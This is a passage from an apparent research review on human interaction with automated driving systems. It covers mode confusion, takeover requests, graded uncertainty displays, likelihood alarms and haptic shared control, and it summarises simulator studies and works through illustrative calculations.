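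Kim's Delft dissertation includes another analysis of what appear to be the same drives, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. It gives more detail about what the drivers did:

| Behaviour | Times observed | Drivers | Simple display | Explicit display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
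| Failed to switch Level 3 off when asked | 19 | 15 | 16 | 3 |
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Kim classed the first three rows as mode confusion, and in nearly half of those cases people kept their hands on the wheel when they did not need to. This wastes some of the benefit of Level 3 but is not dangerous in itself. Taking hands off at Level 2 is more worrying, although in two of the 11 cases the drivers seemed to be testing what the car would do. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, question how well researchers measure mode awareness, since they often infer it from what drivers do. A driver can let go of the wheel while knowing which mode is on.

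Drivers' comments help to separate confusion about the active mode from confusion about responsibility. One driver, who released the wheel at Level 2, complained that it was not clear when the car would help and when he should be in control. Another, who switched between two systems, was still trying to work out the difference between them. Several considered themselves responsible for everything even at Level 3, partly because they believed this was the law, although the legal position during a handover is more complicated.

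Two of the three drivers who were unsure of the mode after a takeover request had expected to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but the car had switched to manual. This is the same mistake as in the invented example. All three drivers were confused after their first takeover request.

Earlier studies found mode confusion in cars with automation no higher than Level 2. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe one by Mica Endsley, who kept a record of driving a Tesla Model S for six months. Mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for the automation was just below the one for the indicators, so she sometimes made the car speed up when she meant to change lanes. In a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues, also with a Model S, some drivers thought the car was steering when only cruise control was on, or when no automation was on at all. They usually discovered the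 mistake from the researchers or the car's movements, and seldom from the display.

### Who drives after the driver intervenes

A driver who touches a pedal or the wheel may switch off all of the automation, part of it or none of it. Between December 2022 and February 2023, Kim asked 838 people online who would be doing what after each kind of intervention. Most lived in the United States or Britain, and about half had used adaptive cruise control. The table shows the share who said the driver would be in charge.

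| What happens | Steering, Level 2 | Steering, Level 3 | Speed, Level 2 | Speed, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 77% | 52% | 87% | 83% |
| Driver turns the wheel | 94% | 85% | 46% | 43% |
| Driver presses the accelerator | 56% | 41% | 86% | 82% |
| Car requests a takeover | – | 94% | – | 93% |

(Kim's text says that 56% expected the *car* to steer after the driver pressed the accelerator at Level 2, but the chart and the statistical model both assign that majority to the driver.)

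People mostly agreed that using a control put them in charge of whatever it controls, but they disagreed about who would control the rest of the driving. They were split about evenly on whether the car would still control its speed after they turned the steering wheel. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so most people had an expectation even where there was no consensus.

Respondents also expected more advanced automation to keep driving after they intervened. At Level 2, more than 99% said they would keep their hands on the wheel after intervening. At Level 3, 34% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel after braking, and 40% said they would not after pressing the accelerator.

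Real cars do not follow a common rule either. Kim compared the manuals of nine brands, mostly for 2022 models. In all nine, braking switched off adaptive cruise control, but in only five did it also switch off the steering assistance. If someone from the survey braked in one of the nine cars, chosen at random, there would be a 23% chance that they expected the car to keep steering and a five-in-nine chance that it would stop, so about one person in eight would wrongly think the car was still steering. This assumes that people's answers are unrelated to the cars they own, and the display or the feel of the wheel might correct some of them. The survey also measured what people expect when they read about a situation, which may differ from what they would notice on the road.

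Kim also asked how people would take control after a takeover request, allowing more than one answer. Most (73%) would put their hands on the wheel, and 34% would press a button. In the Gothenburg car, drivers had to hold down two buttons, but some just put their hands on the wheel and assumed they had taken over. Only 4% of Kim's respondents would use the accelerator, as the BMW driver did, though that response made sense in traffic that was pulling away.

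### Whether a clear ODD helps when a car has several

An ODD does not define who must watch the road, and when a car has several features, their ODDs can also overlap.

The BMW's manual lists 11 requirements for Assisted Driving Mode, 14 for the Plus version and 34 for Personal Pilot. The 34 include a dry road, a vehicle ahead, a mobile phone signal, enough washer fluid and a driver who is not wearing gloves. Few drivers will remember all of these, but they have little need to because the car checks them.

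A driver who had memorised the operating conditions for every mode still could not tell from them which mode was on. In a dry motorway queue at 40 km/h, the conditions for all three modes may be met at once, although one requires the driver's hands and eyes, another only eyes, and Personal Pilot neither. The conditions can only rule modes out. For example, Personal Pilot can't be active at 100 km/h, so the driver must watch the road. A short rule such as "above 60 km/h, you always watch" would probably be more useful than the full ODD.

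Seppelt and colleagues found a confusing array of ODDs in a single Tesla and suggested that carmakers might give a car's features a common ODD. Drivers would then have fewer boundaries to remember. However, they could no longer use the driving conditions as a clue to their responsibilities, because every mode would be available in the same conditions.

Carmakers could instead keep the ODDs from overlapping. If supervised assistance worked only above 60 km/h and unsupervised driving only below it, the speedometer would show whether the driver had to watch the road. But in traffic hovering around 60 km/h, the driver's job would keep changing. A driver in a slow queue would also lose all assistance whenever another requirement for unsupervised driving, such as dry weather, was not met. Compared with a common ODD, separate ODDs make it easier for drivers to know what they must do but harder to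 know where the features work.

### Fewer modes or better displays

The best evidence for better displays is that failures to switch off Level 3 fell from 16 with a simple display to three with an explicit one. Both displays asked drivers to take over, but the explicit one also told them to press and hold the buttons. Five drivers also said a tug on the seatbelt helped them notice the request. These improvements are fairly cheap, and carmakers can add some of them to existing cars with a software update.

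But drivers in that situation already knew that something had to change and only needed to be told how. The same display did not reduce confusion about what Level 2 and Level 3 required of them. Novakazi and colleagues argue that people interpret the display based on expectations from their own cars and the media. More text may not help, because some drivers said they had no time to read it during a takeover. Kim reports that a driver in the study by Wilson and colleagues missed an unintended switch-off even though the car displayed it and made a sound.

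Having fewer modes would eliminate some of these mistakes. Supervised hands-free driving, which the BMW offers and which is one of the two modes of Ford's BlueCruise, may be the best one to remove. It feels much like Level 3, since in both the driver's hands are free while the car steers. Without it, drivers could follow a simple rule: they watch the road when their hands are on the wheel, and the car monitors it when their hands are off. However, many buyers want hands-free driving, and some drivers would let go of the wheel anyway, as five of the 16 drivers in Gothenburg did.

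None of these studies compared cars with different numbers of modes, so the argument for having fewer is largely untested. Reducing the number of modes is still the more convincing remedy for confusion about responsibility, because it leaves drivers fewer modes to confuse with one another.

Carmakers could also keep the modes but make the changes between them more consistent, as Kim recommends. One rule would be that any intervention by the driver switches everything off. This would be easy to explain, but 54% of respondents expected a Level 2 car to keep controlling its speed after they turned the wheel, and at first they would make the dangerous mistake of assuming that it still was. If turning the wheel switched off only the automated steering, the other 46% would merely control the speed when they did not need to. Leaving more of the automation on is therefore safer for new drivers, provided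 that every brand adopts the same rule.

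## Showing a limit as a sharp line or as a degree of confidence

A driver who knows which mode is on and what it requires still needs to know when the car is nearing a limit. The takeover request in Regulation 157 is a single signal, whereas a graded display shows, continuously or in several steps, how close the car is to a limit or the system's confidence in what its sensors detect.

A car's ODD might allow up to 2.5 mm of rain an hour. If the rain strengthens steadily from 1.5 mm an hour to that limit over four minutes, a single signal at the limit gives a driver who has been reading a few seconds to respond. A graded display would change throughout those four minutes, so the driver could put the book away and look at the traffic before the car reaches its limit. In a sudden cloudburst, both displays would change at almost the same moment, so the grading would add nothing.

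The single signal is much easier to test. An inspector can check with a stopwatch whether the request came in time and whether it intensified within 4 seconds. It is harder to set a pass mark for a row of bars that drops from five to four, because someone would first have to decide what a driver should do at four. The single signal also leaves no doubt about when the duty to act begins.

One argument for showing a limit as a degree of confidence is that it should improve what Lee and See call the resolution of trust, so that drivers trust the car less in heavy rain without trusting it less in sunshine. It would also show drivers when the car's reliability changes, which may help them monitor it, since people in the 1993 gauge-watching experiment monitored better when reliability varied.

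### A cruise control that showed its braking limit

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a continuous display on 24 people in a driving simulator. The cruise control kept 1.5 seconds behind the car in front but could use only a third of the car's braking power. One group had a small dashboard screen showing a yellow shape, and the other had no display. The shape sank as the gap to the car in front shrank, grew taller as a collision came closer, and widened as the closing speed rose. Dashed lines marked the point where the cruise control would reach its braking limit.

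In heavy traffic, the car in front repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often and had no collisions, while drivers without it had five. Seppelt and Lee report this difference as statistically significant, but even if the display had no effect, five independent collisions would all fall in the same one of two equal groups one time in 16. One careless driver could also have caused several of them. The braking results are more convincing because they come from many more events.

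While the cruise control was working normally, drivers with and without the display had it switched on about two thirds of the time, so the display did not discourage its use. Drivers with the display were better at switching it off when it could not cope, which is the pattern expected from improved resolution.

In the rain drives, heavy rain blinded the radar for up to five seconds at a time, and the shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier. The display made no significant difference to braking, possibly because drivers seldom used the cruise control in the rain and so met few failures. In traffic, the display had compared a known braking limit with a measured gap, whereas in the rain it showed how far the driver could trust the sensors. The good result in traffic is therefore stronger evidence for showing the distance to a limit than for showing confidence.

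Seppelt and Lee measured braking and use of the cruise control but did not measure where drivers looked. They found no sign that the display made driving harder, and it helped people keep a steadier following distance when they drove manually. They suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them, although neither group received a warning based on the cruise control's limits.

### Displays of the car's own uncertainty

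Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, put a drawing of an uncertain face in the instrument cluster. It appeared in unclear situations, such as when the vehicle ahead was driving between two lanes. The car never issued a takeover request, so drivers had to decide whether to intervene. When the automation failed, those who saw the face intervened with more time left before a collision. They also understood the situation better and trusted the automation more.

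The face was either present or absent, so this experiment does not show that several levels work better than one. The face was closer to a single early signal to pay attention rather than take over.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed drivers the car's ability as seven bars, each representing one level. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report that drivers with the bars in that study spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without them, but took over faster. They also note that earlier research had concentrated on trust and takeovers and had largely not examined the effect on workload.

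Their own experiment measured workload in 34 people, who spent 20 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car on a British motorway with a visual search task to do on a tablet. As fog cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to 90, one group saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument cluster speed up from 50 to 140 beats per minute. The other group saw no heartbeat. At the end, in the thickest fog, both groups received a takeover request 7 seconds before reaching a stopped car.

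| | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds (difference not significant) |
| Shortest time to collision, on average | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration, on average | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Trust in thicker fog | Fell | Did not change |
| Attention to the road in thicker fog | Rose | Did not change significantly |

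The heartbeat group did not react significantly faster, but they swerved less sharply and kept further from danger, probably because they already knew what was around them. Drivers without the heartbeat could see the fog through the windscreen, but it did not change their trust or attention. They may not have realised that fog affected the car's sensors as well as their vision.

However, drivers spent about 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at the heartbeat display. They completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather, and reported more effort, though their other workload ratings did not differ significantly. Participants particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. This is a serious drawback at Level 3, where the system is meant to let the driver do something else.

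Drivers might also stop checking the display. In *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, Kunze (2019) raises the concern that people absorbed in another task will miss changes on any display they must look at directly. Coloured light at the edge of vision or vibration in the seat might avoid this, but drivers may also fail to notice a signal that they can comfortably ignore.

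### Whether looking away more is over-reliance

The drivers in Helldin's study looked away more but still took over faster. If the car is at Level 3 and its bars are accurate, this is not over-reliance, because a driver who reads at seven bars and looks up at two relies on the car about as much as its abilities justify. At Level 2, the same driver is neglecting the job, because the driver must watch the road however many bars are showing. A graded display in a Level 2 car could easily lead drivers to think otherwise.

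The driver also comes to depend on the display, so its accuracy matters as much as the car's. The earlier arithmetic of glances can show how much. There, a driver who looked up every *T* seconds responded to a hazard in time with a chance of 3/*T*, if *T* was more than 3. Suppose now that a display gives timely warning of a share *w* of the car's failures, and that the driver always responds to it. The chance becomes

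*w* + (1 − *w*) × 3/*T*.

Without a display, a driver who looks up every 6 seconds responds in time to 50% of failures. Suppose a display reassures this driver enough to look up only every 12 seconds. If it warns of 80% of failures, the driver responds in time to 85%. If it warns of only 20%, the driver responds in time to 40% and would have been safer without it. The display has to warn of one failure in three for the driver to do as well as without it.

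Even a good display makes the failures it misses more dangerous, because the driver's chance of catching one falls from 50% to 25%, whatever the value of *w*. In the heartbeat experiment, *w* was effectively 100%, because the only failure came when the display was at its highest reading. Its result therefore cannot show what happens when a driver who has learned to rely on the display meets a failure it does not predict.

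### A warning cloud, sounds and a vibrating wheel

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) tested a stepped display at Level 2 and gave people more time to get used to it. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used a simulator once a week for three weeks. The first and last sessions included half an hour of mixed driving, with 20 bends, traffic jams, foggy areas and stretches with worn lane markings, four of which made the automation suspend some of its control.

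One group had an ordinary visual display. The other also saw a yellow cloud as the car approached a limit and a larger red one when the car was about to reach the limit, with a message giving the cause and what to do. For this group, descending notes and jerks in the steering wheel also signalled that control was returning to the driver.

Of the four situations, the richer interface improved driving only in fog. After the automation suspended there, drivers with this interface averaged about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the other drivers. The interface made no significant difference in bends, on worn markings or in traffic jams.

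Drivers with the cloud looked at the instrument cluster more before bends and worn markings. Before worn markings, they spent an average of about 13% of their looking time on it, against 5% with the ordinary display. The figures for bends are hard to interpret because the paper's text and table are inconsistent. Monsaingeon and colleagues take the extra looking as a sign of appropriate attention, but it did not lead to better steering, and a driver approaching a sharp bend also needs to look at the bend.

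Driving improved only in fog, but drivers did not look at the cluster more there. They may have noticed the cloud at the edge of their vision, or the sounds and jerks may have helped. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it presented the cloud, sounds and jerks together.

The richer interface raised reported workload from 16.2 to 21.6 out of 60, though workload fell with practice in both groups. Drivers who used it were more aware that the automation had limits in bends and traffic jams, but they did not learn about its limits any faster than the other drivers over the three weeks. Their trust grew more than the other group's, which is slightly worrying because a display that increases trust but barely improves driving could encourage the over-reliance it is supposed to prevent.

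### What two alarms can do that one cannot

A stepped signal can also help with false alarms. A likelihood alarm uses several different signals, depending on how probable the danger is. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as related to the uncertainty displays tried in cars.

Suppose a car assesses 10,000 stretches of road and cannot handle 500 of them. A single alarm sounds for 95% of those 500 and, wrongly, for 20% of the rest. A two-colour warning instead shows red for 70% of the 500 and 2% of the rest, and amber for 25% of the 500 and 18% of the rest.

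| Signal | Car cannot handle the road | Car can handle the road | Share of signals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 475 | 1,900 | 20% |
| Red | 350 | 190 | 65% |
| Amber | 125 | 1,710 | 7% |
| No signal, in either design | 25 | 7,600 | – |

The red and amber rows add up to the single alarm, so the car's sensors are no better than before. The single alarm is wrong four times in five because most of the road is safe, which also explains the needless takeover requests in light rain. Splitting it into red and amber separates the alarms that are probably right from those that are probably wrong.

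Whether two colours help depends on how drivers respond to them. Suppose drivers respond to each alarm about as often as it is right. With the single alarm, they respond one time in five and deal with 95 of the 500 dangerous stretches. With two colours, they deal with about 235, and their needless responses fall from 380 to about 240.

A more conscientious driver could do worse with two colours. Someone who responded to every alarm would deal with 475 dangerous stretches. If the same driver decided that amber was usually wrong and responded only to red, the number would fall to 350.

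The response to amber therefore has to be easy. With almost 14 false ambers for every true one, few drivers would be willing to take the wheel each time. Looking up for a few seconds is more reasonable, though drivers may tire of even that. Lu and colleagues cite research by Tijerina and colleagues (2017) in which frequent notices of uncertainty that required no response led to a "cry wolf" effect.

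### Asking the driver to look before asking them to drive

Lu and colleagues tested this kind of easy request in a simulated Level 3 car with 41 people. Twelve seconds before a pedestrian crossing, the car said "Please monitor" and displayed a yellow eye. For this it needed only a map showing where pedestrians were likely to cross. If the car then detected someone on the crossing, it issued a takeover request seven seconds later. If nobody was there, it cancelled the first request and kept driving.

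The same people also drove a version with only the takeover request, which came 5 seconds before a collision. When a request to monitor came first, they looked at the road, responded to the takeover request faster and kept a longer time to collision. They also reported lower workload, higher trust and greater acceptance. The heartbeat had raised effort because people had to keep checking it, whereas the request to monitor signalled when to look.

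The two-step version gave people 12 seconds' notice that something might happen, and the one-step version gave them 5. Some of the benefit may come from the extra time, and a single takeover request 12 seconds ahead might have worked equally well. But the car cannot determine 12 seconds ahead whether someone will be crossing. An early takeover request would have made people drive across every empty crossing, so the gentler first step makes the early notice practical.

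*Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), a Delft master's project with Honda's research institute, raises the same question. Participants drove manually in a simulator while wearing a belt with 16 small vibrating motors that showed the direction of approaching cars. In a foggy tunnel, the system could detect an approaching car but could not identify its lane until the car was 33 metres away. One version of the belt did not vibrate until the system was confident of the lane. The other swept the vibration back and forth across both lanes to indicate a car somewhere in that direction.

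People performed better with the version that signalled its uncertainty. The other cars in the simulation approached at a relative speed of 40 km/h, so a belt that gave only certain signals could provide about 3 seconds' notice, while uncertain signals could begin 9 seconds ahead. In Krueger's dissertation, which appears to cover the same research, people rated the uncertain signals as just as useful and satisfying as the precise ones. These drivers were already steering and watching the road, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have stopped watching.

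Ebadi compared three dashboards in a Level 2 simulator before developing the training program described earlier. Forty-two people drove through seven situations in which the car reached the edge of its ODD. With the simplest dashboard, they took back control 1.5 seconds before the hazard on average. A dashboard similar to those in Level 2 cars of the time raised this to 4.1 seconds, and one that also showed the road's geometry raised it to 6.4. At 90 km/h, a car travels almost 60 metres in the 2.3 seconds between the last two. The best dashboard gave drivers a reason to expect trouble at a particular place, which may be more useful than a general level of confidence.

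An experiment outside driving supports that suspicion. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a task, with advice from an automated system. They used the advice more accurately when the system was more transparent, but not when it stated its confidence. Choosing a vehicle is very different from taking over a car at speed, but the result suggests that an accurate confidence level may not be useful.

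More recently, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) in Beijing based three levels of alert on the driver's decisions rather than on information about the car. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, they tested voice alerts that became more urgent as drivers' decisions moved further from what the researchers' model calculated as best. The alerts improved decisions but required some extra mental effort, and only eight people tried them.

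In the team's larger experiments, with 54 participants each, people who had more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best decision available. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a possible collision, whatever the car suggested. A graded display is therefore likely to be most useful well before a limit. In the last few seconds, a plain instruction suits drivers better than a degree of confidence.

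### When the car is confident and wrong

All of these displays depend on the car detecting that it is in difficulty. It can do this for many condition limits, because rain, fog and faded markings affect its sensors in ways that it can measure. Performance limits are harder to detect, because a car that misses a stationary lorry may register an empty road and display high confidence as it drives towards the lorry. Ebadi likewise notes that dashboards cannot warn of a hazard that the system has not detected.

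This can happen even if the display is accurate. Suppose a car shows high confidence for 99,000 of every 100,000 kilometres and fails once per 10,000 kilometres on those roads. It shows low confidence for the other 1,000 kilometres and fails once per 500. The display correctly identifies the roads where failure is 20 times as likely per kilometre. But because the car drives so much farther on the easier roads, it will fail about ten times while showing high confidence and only twice while showing low confidence. A driver who looks up only when confidence is low will be looking away during about five of every six failures.

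If a car does not detect a lorry, it will not issue a takeover request, and a graded display will not show a drop in confidence either. The graded display may do more harm, because a full row of bars is a positive signal that everything is fine. Designers could leave the display blank unless confidence falls, but drivers would probably learn to find the blank screen reassuring too.

Lu and colleagues tested what happens when part of the warning fails. In a final drive, the car asked people to monitor the road before a crossing but did not follow with a takeover request, although they needed to act. People responded later than when they received both requests, and some did not respond at all. Earlier drives had shown that monitoring requests got people to look at the road, but some people were apparently waiting for the takeover request before acting.

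## Switching control outright or sharing it by degrees

A graded display changes what the driver knows, but control still passes from the car to the driver all at once. Some engineers have tried making the transfer gradual, so that the car and the driver steer together for a few seconds or even a whole journey.

One equation covers both arrangements:

*u* = *a* × (human input) + (1 − *a*) × (machine input).

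Here *u* is the command that reaches the wheels, and *a* is the driver's share of authority. Switching allows only *a* = 0, when the machine controls the car, or *a* = 1, when the driver does. Shared control also allows values in between.

Sharing control is attractive because drivers need time to steady a car after taking over. *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019), a master's thesis from Delft, cites one study in which this took 6 to 9 seconds and another in which it took up to 40 seconds. A system that shared control could keep helping during that time. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, a post on a Springer Nature site, mentions an assumption that systems which switch off whenever the driver intervenes encourage misuse and disengagement.

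### When two good decisions cancel out

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry with room to pass on either side. The driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to the left, and the machine steers 10 degrees to the right. Either input alone would avoid the lorry, but with *a* = 0.5 the combined command is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, and the car continues straight towards it.

| Driver | Machine | Driver's share, *a* | Result |
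|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 10° right | 0.5 | Straight ahead |
| 10° left | 10° right | 1 | 10° left |
| 10° left | 10° right | 0 | 10° right |
| 30° left | 10° right | 0.5 | 10° left |
| 10° left | Straight ahead | 0.5 | 5° left |

The last row shows the case where the machine has not detected the lorry. The driver gets only half the steering angle they asked for, so a swerve that should have moved the car 2 metres sideways moves it about 1 metre in the same time. Drivers can compensate by turning the wheel further, but only if they realise that the machine is reducing their steering.

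### Sharing the steering wheel itself

In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) criticise systems that mix the operator's input with the automation's out of the operator's sight. People who can't tell what the automation is contributing find it hard to know when or how to disagree with it. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same steering wheel, and the wheel's position alone determines where the car goes. A driver who disagrees with the automation feels the wheel resist.

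A simple model shows how this changes the equation. The machine acts like a spring of stiffness *k*ₘ that pulls the wheel towards the machine's preferred angle, *θ*ₘ. The driver's arms act like another spring, of stiffness *k*ₕ, that pulls it towards *θ*ₕ. Ignoring the wheel's own tendency to return to the centre, it settles at the angle *θ* where the two forces balance:

*k*ₕ(*θ*ₕ − *θ*) = *k*ₘ(*θ* − *θ*ₘ).

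Solving for *θ* gives the earlier equation, with *a* = *k*ₕ / (*k*ₕ + *k*ₘ). The driver's share now depends on how firmly the driver holds the wheel. If the two springs are equally stiff, the car still heads for the lorry. But if the driver tenses up and triples *k*ₕ, *a* rises to 0.75 and the wheel turns 5 degrees to the left. If the driver rests only one relaxed finger on the wheel, *a* is close to zero.

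The designer chooses *k*ₘ, which Abbink and colleagues call the level of haptic authority. A weak spring gives little help, and a very stiff one is hard to override. They describe a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the visual demand of driving by about 29%. But when drivers had to leave the lane to avoid objects, those with guidance hit more objects than those without, because the wheel kept pulling them back.

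A later design avoids this conflict by letting the driver choose the side. When an obstacle appears, the wheel becomes easier to turn away from the angle that would steer the car into it. Once the driver has picked a side, the system guides the car round. Abbink and colleagues report that, in a simulator, this reduced crashes compared with manual driving, and drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating signals for drivers, cites another experiment in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before reaching an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with haptic shared control and 21.2% without.

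### The horse and the rider

Frank Flemisch and others compared shared control to riding a horse. The horse finds its own way on a loose rein while the rider feels what it is doing, but the rider decides the path on a tight rein. In the aircraft version, the machine's spring is stiff in loose-rein mode and softer in tight-rein mode, and a pilot who keeps pushing firmly on the stick moves from loose to tight. Flemisch extended the idea to cars, although Abbink and colleagues found few published experiments on it.

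The comparison with a horse is least convincing for silent failures. A horse will usually refuse to walk into a lorry whatever the rider is doing, but a car that has not detected the lorry will drive into it when the driver has handed it most of the control.

The horse-and-rider design is an example of *adaptable* automation, in which the person changes how much the machine does. In *adaptive* automation, the system makes the change, for example when the person's workload or the risk rises. Abbink and colleagues built an adaptive lane-keeping system that stiffened the wheel as the car drifted towards the edge of its lane.

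Adaptive automation can help a driver who is too busy to ask for help, but it also adds changes that the driver may not notice, which makes mode confusion more likely. It is also unclear whether a distracted driver should get less control or more. Distracted drivers steer badly, but research on complacency suggests that people monitor better when they get some of the work back from time to time.

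### Gradual transfer after a takeover request

The best results for gradual transfer come from Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*. They put 23 people with no experience of automated driving in a simulated Level 3 car at 80 km/h. Boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead as the car issued a takeover request, which left drivers 4.5 seconds to avoid them. In half the runs, the steering wheel also guided the driver around the boxes.

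| What the driver had been doing | Collisions without guidance | Collisions with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Naming colours shown on a phone | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Finding screws in a bag | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Typing text backwards on a phone | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

The reduction was statistically significant for all three tasks. Only drivers doing the colour task began to steer significantly sooner with guidance, after 1.1 seconds instead of 1.4, so most of the benefit probably came from better steering once drivers had started.

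These effects are large, but almost two thirds of the people with no other task crashed without guidance, which suggests that the manoeuvre was unusually difficult in this simulator. The same software dropped the boxes and guided the wheel, so the experiment tested guidance only when the system had detected the obstacle, not when it had missed it.

Van Dintel's results were more mixed. Thirty people drove a moving simulator at 100 km/h and had 5 or 7 seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. In one version the automated steering switched off as soon as they intervened, and in the other it weakened to haptic guidance. With guidance, drivers followed a steadier path but passed closer to the obstacles. The drivers and the guidance pushed against each other more when drivers had 5 seconds to take over than when they had 7.

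The guidance may explain this, because it always followed a lane change lasting 4 seconds. A driver who took 2 seconds to respond to a request that gave 5 seconds' warning had only 3 seconds left and needed to steer faster than the guidance allowed. Van Dintel concluded that the guidance helped drivers steady the car but limited sharp swerves.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, fixed *a* at 0.5 for both the steering and the pedals, and took the machine's half from a recording of an experienced driver. In a simulator, 32 people took over with either shared or full control, just before or just as the car in front braked hard.

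Drivers' shortest time to collision was longer, and therefore safer, on average with shared control. In the more urgent situation, it improved by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 of the 32 drivers. But several drivers crashed with shared control in that situation, and people generally braked later than with full control. Zhou and colleagues suggest that drivers may have been waiting for the car to help, which would be over-reliance in the few seconds when they were supposed to be taking charge.

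Waiting is risky if the machine does not brake. A driver with full control who brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 50 km/h stops in 12 metres. With *a* = 0.5 and no braking from the machine, a driver who presses the pedal equally hard stops in 24 metres.

Zhou and colleagues blame the poorer results on mental workload and recommend training. The evidence for this is thin, because in their comparison of drivers in the urgent situation, the group that did clearly worse with shared control had only one person.

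### How to fade the support out

Only one of these experiments used a real car. Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, tested 26 people at 36 km/h on a closed site. Both of their methods transferred control gradually. One faded out the automated steering force at a fixed rate. The other monitored the driver's attention and steering, guided the wheel firmly at first, and made only small corrections once the driver had recovered.

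Drivers reached stable steering after an average of 4.4 seconds with the adaptive method, compared with about 8 seconds with the fixed fade, and they steered more consistently. These times are longer than most takeover times because Lv and colleagues measured until the steering had settled, not until the driver first touched the controls. The results favor the adaptive fade over the fixed one, but the test did not include emergencies or a version that switched off at once, so it does not show whether fading is better than switching.

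Newer designs also adjust the driver's share to the driver's ability, but many have been tested only with simulated drivers. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RDAS*, report that their design reduced a measure of conflict between driver and machine by at least 71% compared with other strategies. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) describes steadier lane changes in simulation and leaves tests with people to future work. A simulated driver is unlikely to panic or wait for the car to act, so these results provide little evidence about the problems that Zhou and colleagues found.

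*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested only immediate transfer, despite the "shared control" in its title. Pressing the brake in the simulator gave the driver full control at once. Forty-one people, aged 23 on average, each made 32 takeovers as they approached roadworks at 100 km/h, with 4 to 10 seconds' notice. About 349 of the 1,312 takeovers, or 27%, involved a collision. Immediate transfer clearly went badly here, but the study had no gradual version to compare it with.

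A shared-control system could use the study's model to decide when a driver needs help. The model uses the first moments of a takeover to estimate how uncertain, cautious and slow the driver is, then predicts the next 3 seconds. In a sample of 200 collisions, it gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5% of cases and at least 2 seconds' in 58.5%. For a simple model that assumed every car would hold its speed and direction, the figures were 22% and 15%.

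A car could use such warnings to take back some control from a driver who is about to crash. But Sun and colleagues ran this test only on takeovers that involved a collision, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a model that always predicted a crash would have scored 100%. On the road, a false alarm could make the car resist a driver who is steering correctly.

### What happens when the support stops

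A driver who has been steering against the machine can overshoot when it disengages. In the fourth row of the first table, the driver holds the wheel 30 degrees to the left to get 10 degrees of steering. If the machine suddenly disengages, *a* jumps to 1 and the car steers the full 30 degrees. With haptic control, the force the driver has been pushing against disappears, so the wheel may jerk.

Fading out the system's torque avoids the jerk of an abrupt switch, but the driver has to work against the system for longer. Lv and colleagues used a fixed fade that removed 2.5 newton metres of torque per second. At that rate, a system applying 5 newton metres to the wheel would take 2 seconds to release it, which is harmless on an empty road but far too long if the system is steering towards an obstacle.

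The support can also return at the wrong moment. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic shared control with a switching system that gave the driver full authority as soon as they applied a small force to the wheel. The automation began to take over again one second after the force dropped. A driver who swerved round a hazard and then relaxed would hand the car back to the automation that had just failed. The researchers note that both systems were deliberately basic and lacked features such as takeover requests.

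Much less is known about after-effects over months. Abbink and colleagues wrote in 2011 that researchers had hardly tested haptic shared control for over-reliance, dependence on the system or loss of skill, and had usually compared it with manual driving rather than automation. Later experiments are too short to fill the gap, with main trials lasting about 14 minutes per person for George and colleagues and 20 minutes for Zhou and colleagues. Drivers who keep steering may plausibly stay more alert than drivers who only watch, but the evidence so far is about how well they steer.

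### Who is responsible when both are steering

In the study by George and colleagues, 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 km/h. They controlled only the steering. In every automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to steer away.

The more drivers and the automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt the car understood them. Drivers commented that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go increased it. The participants were young and from one university, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

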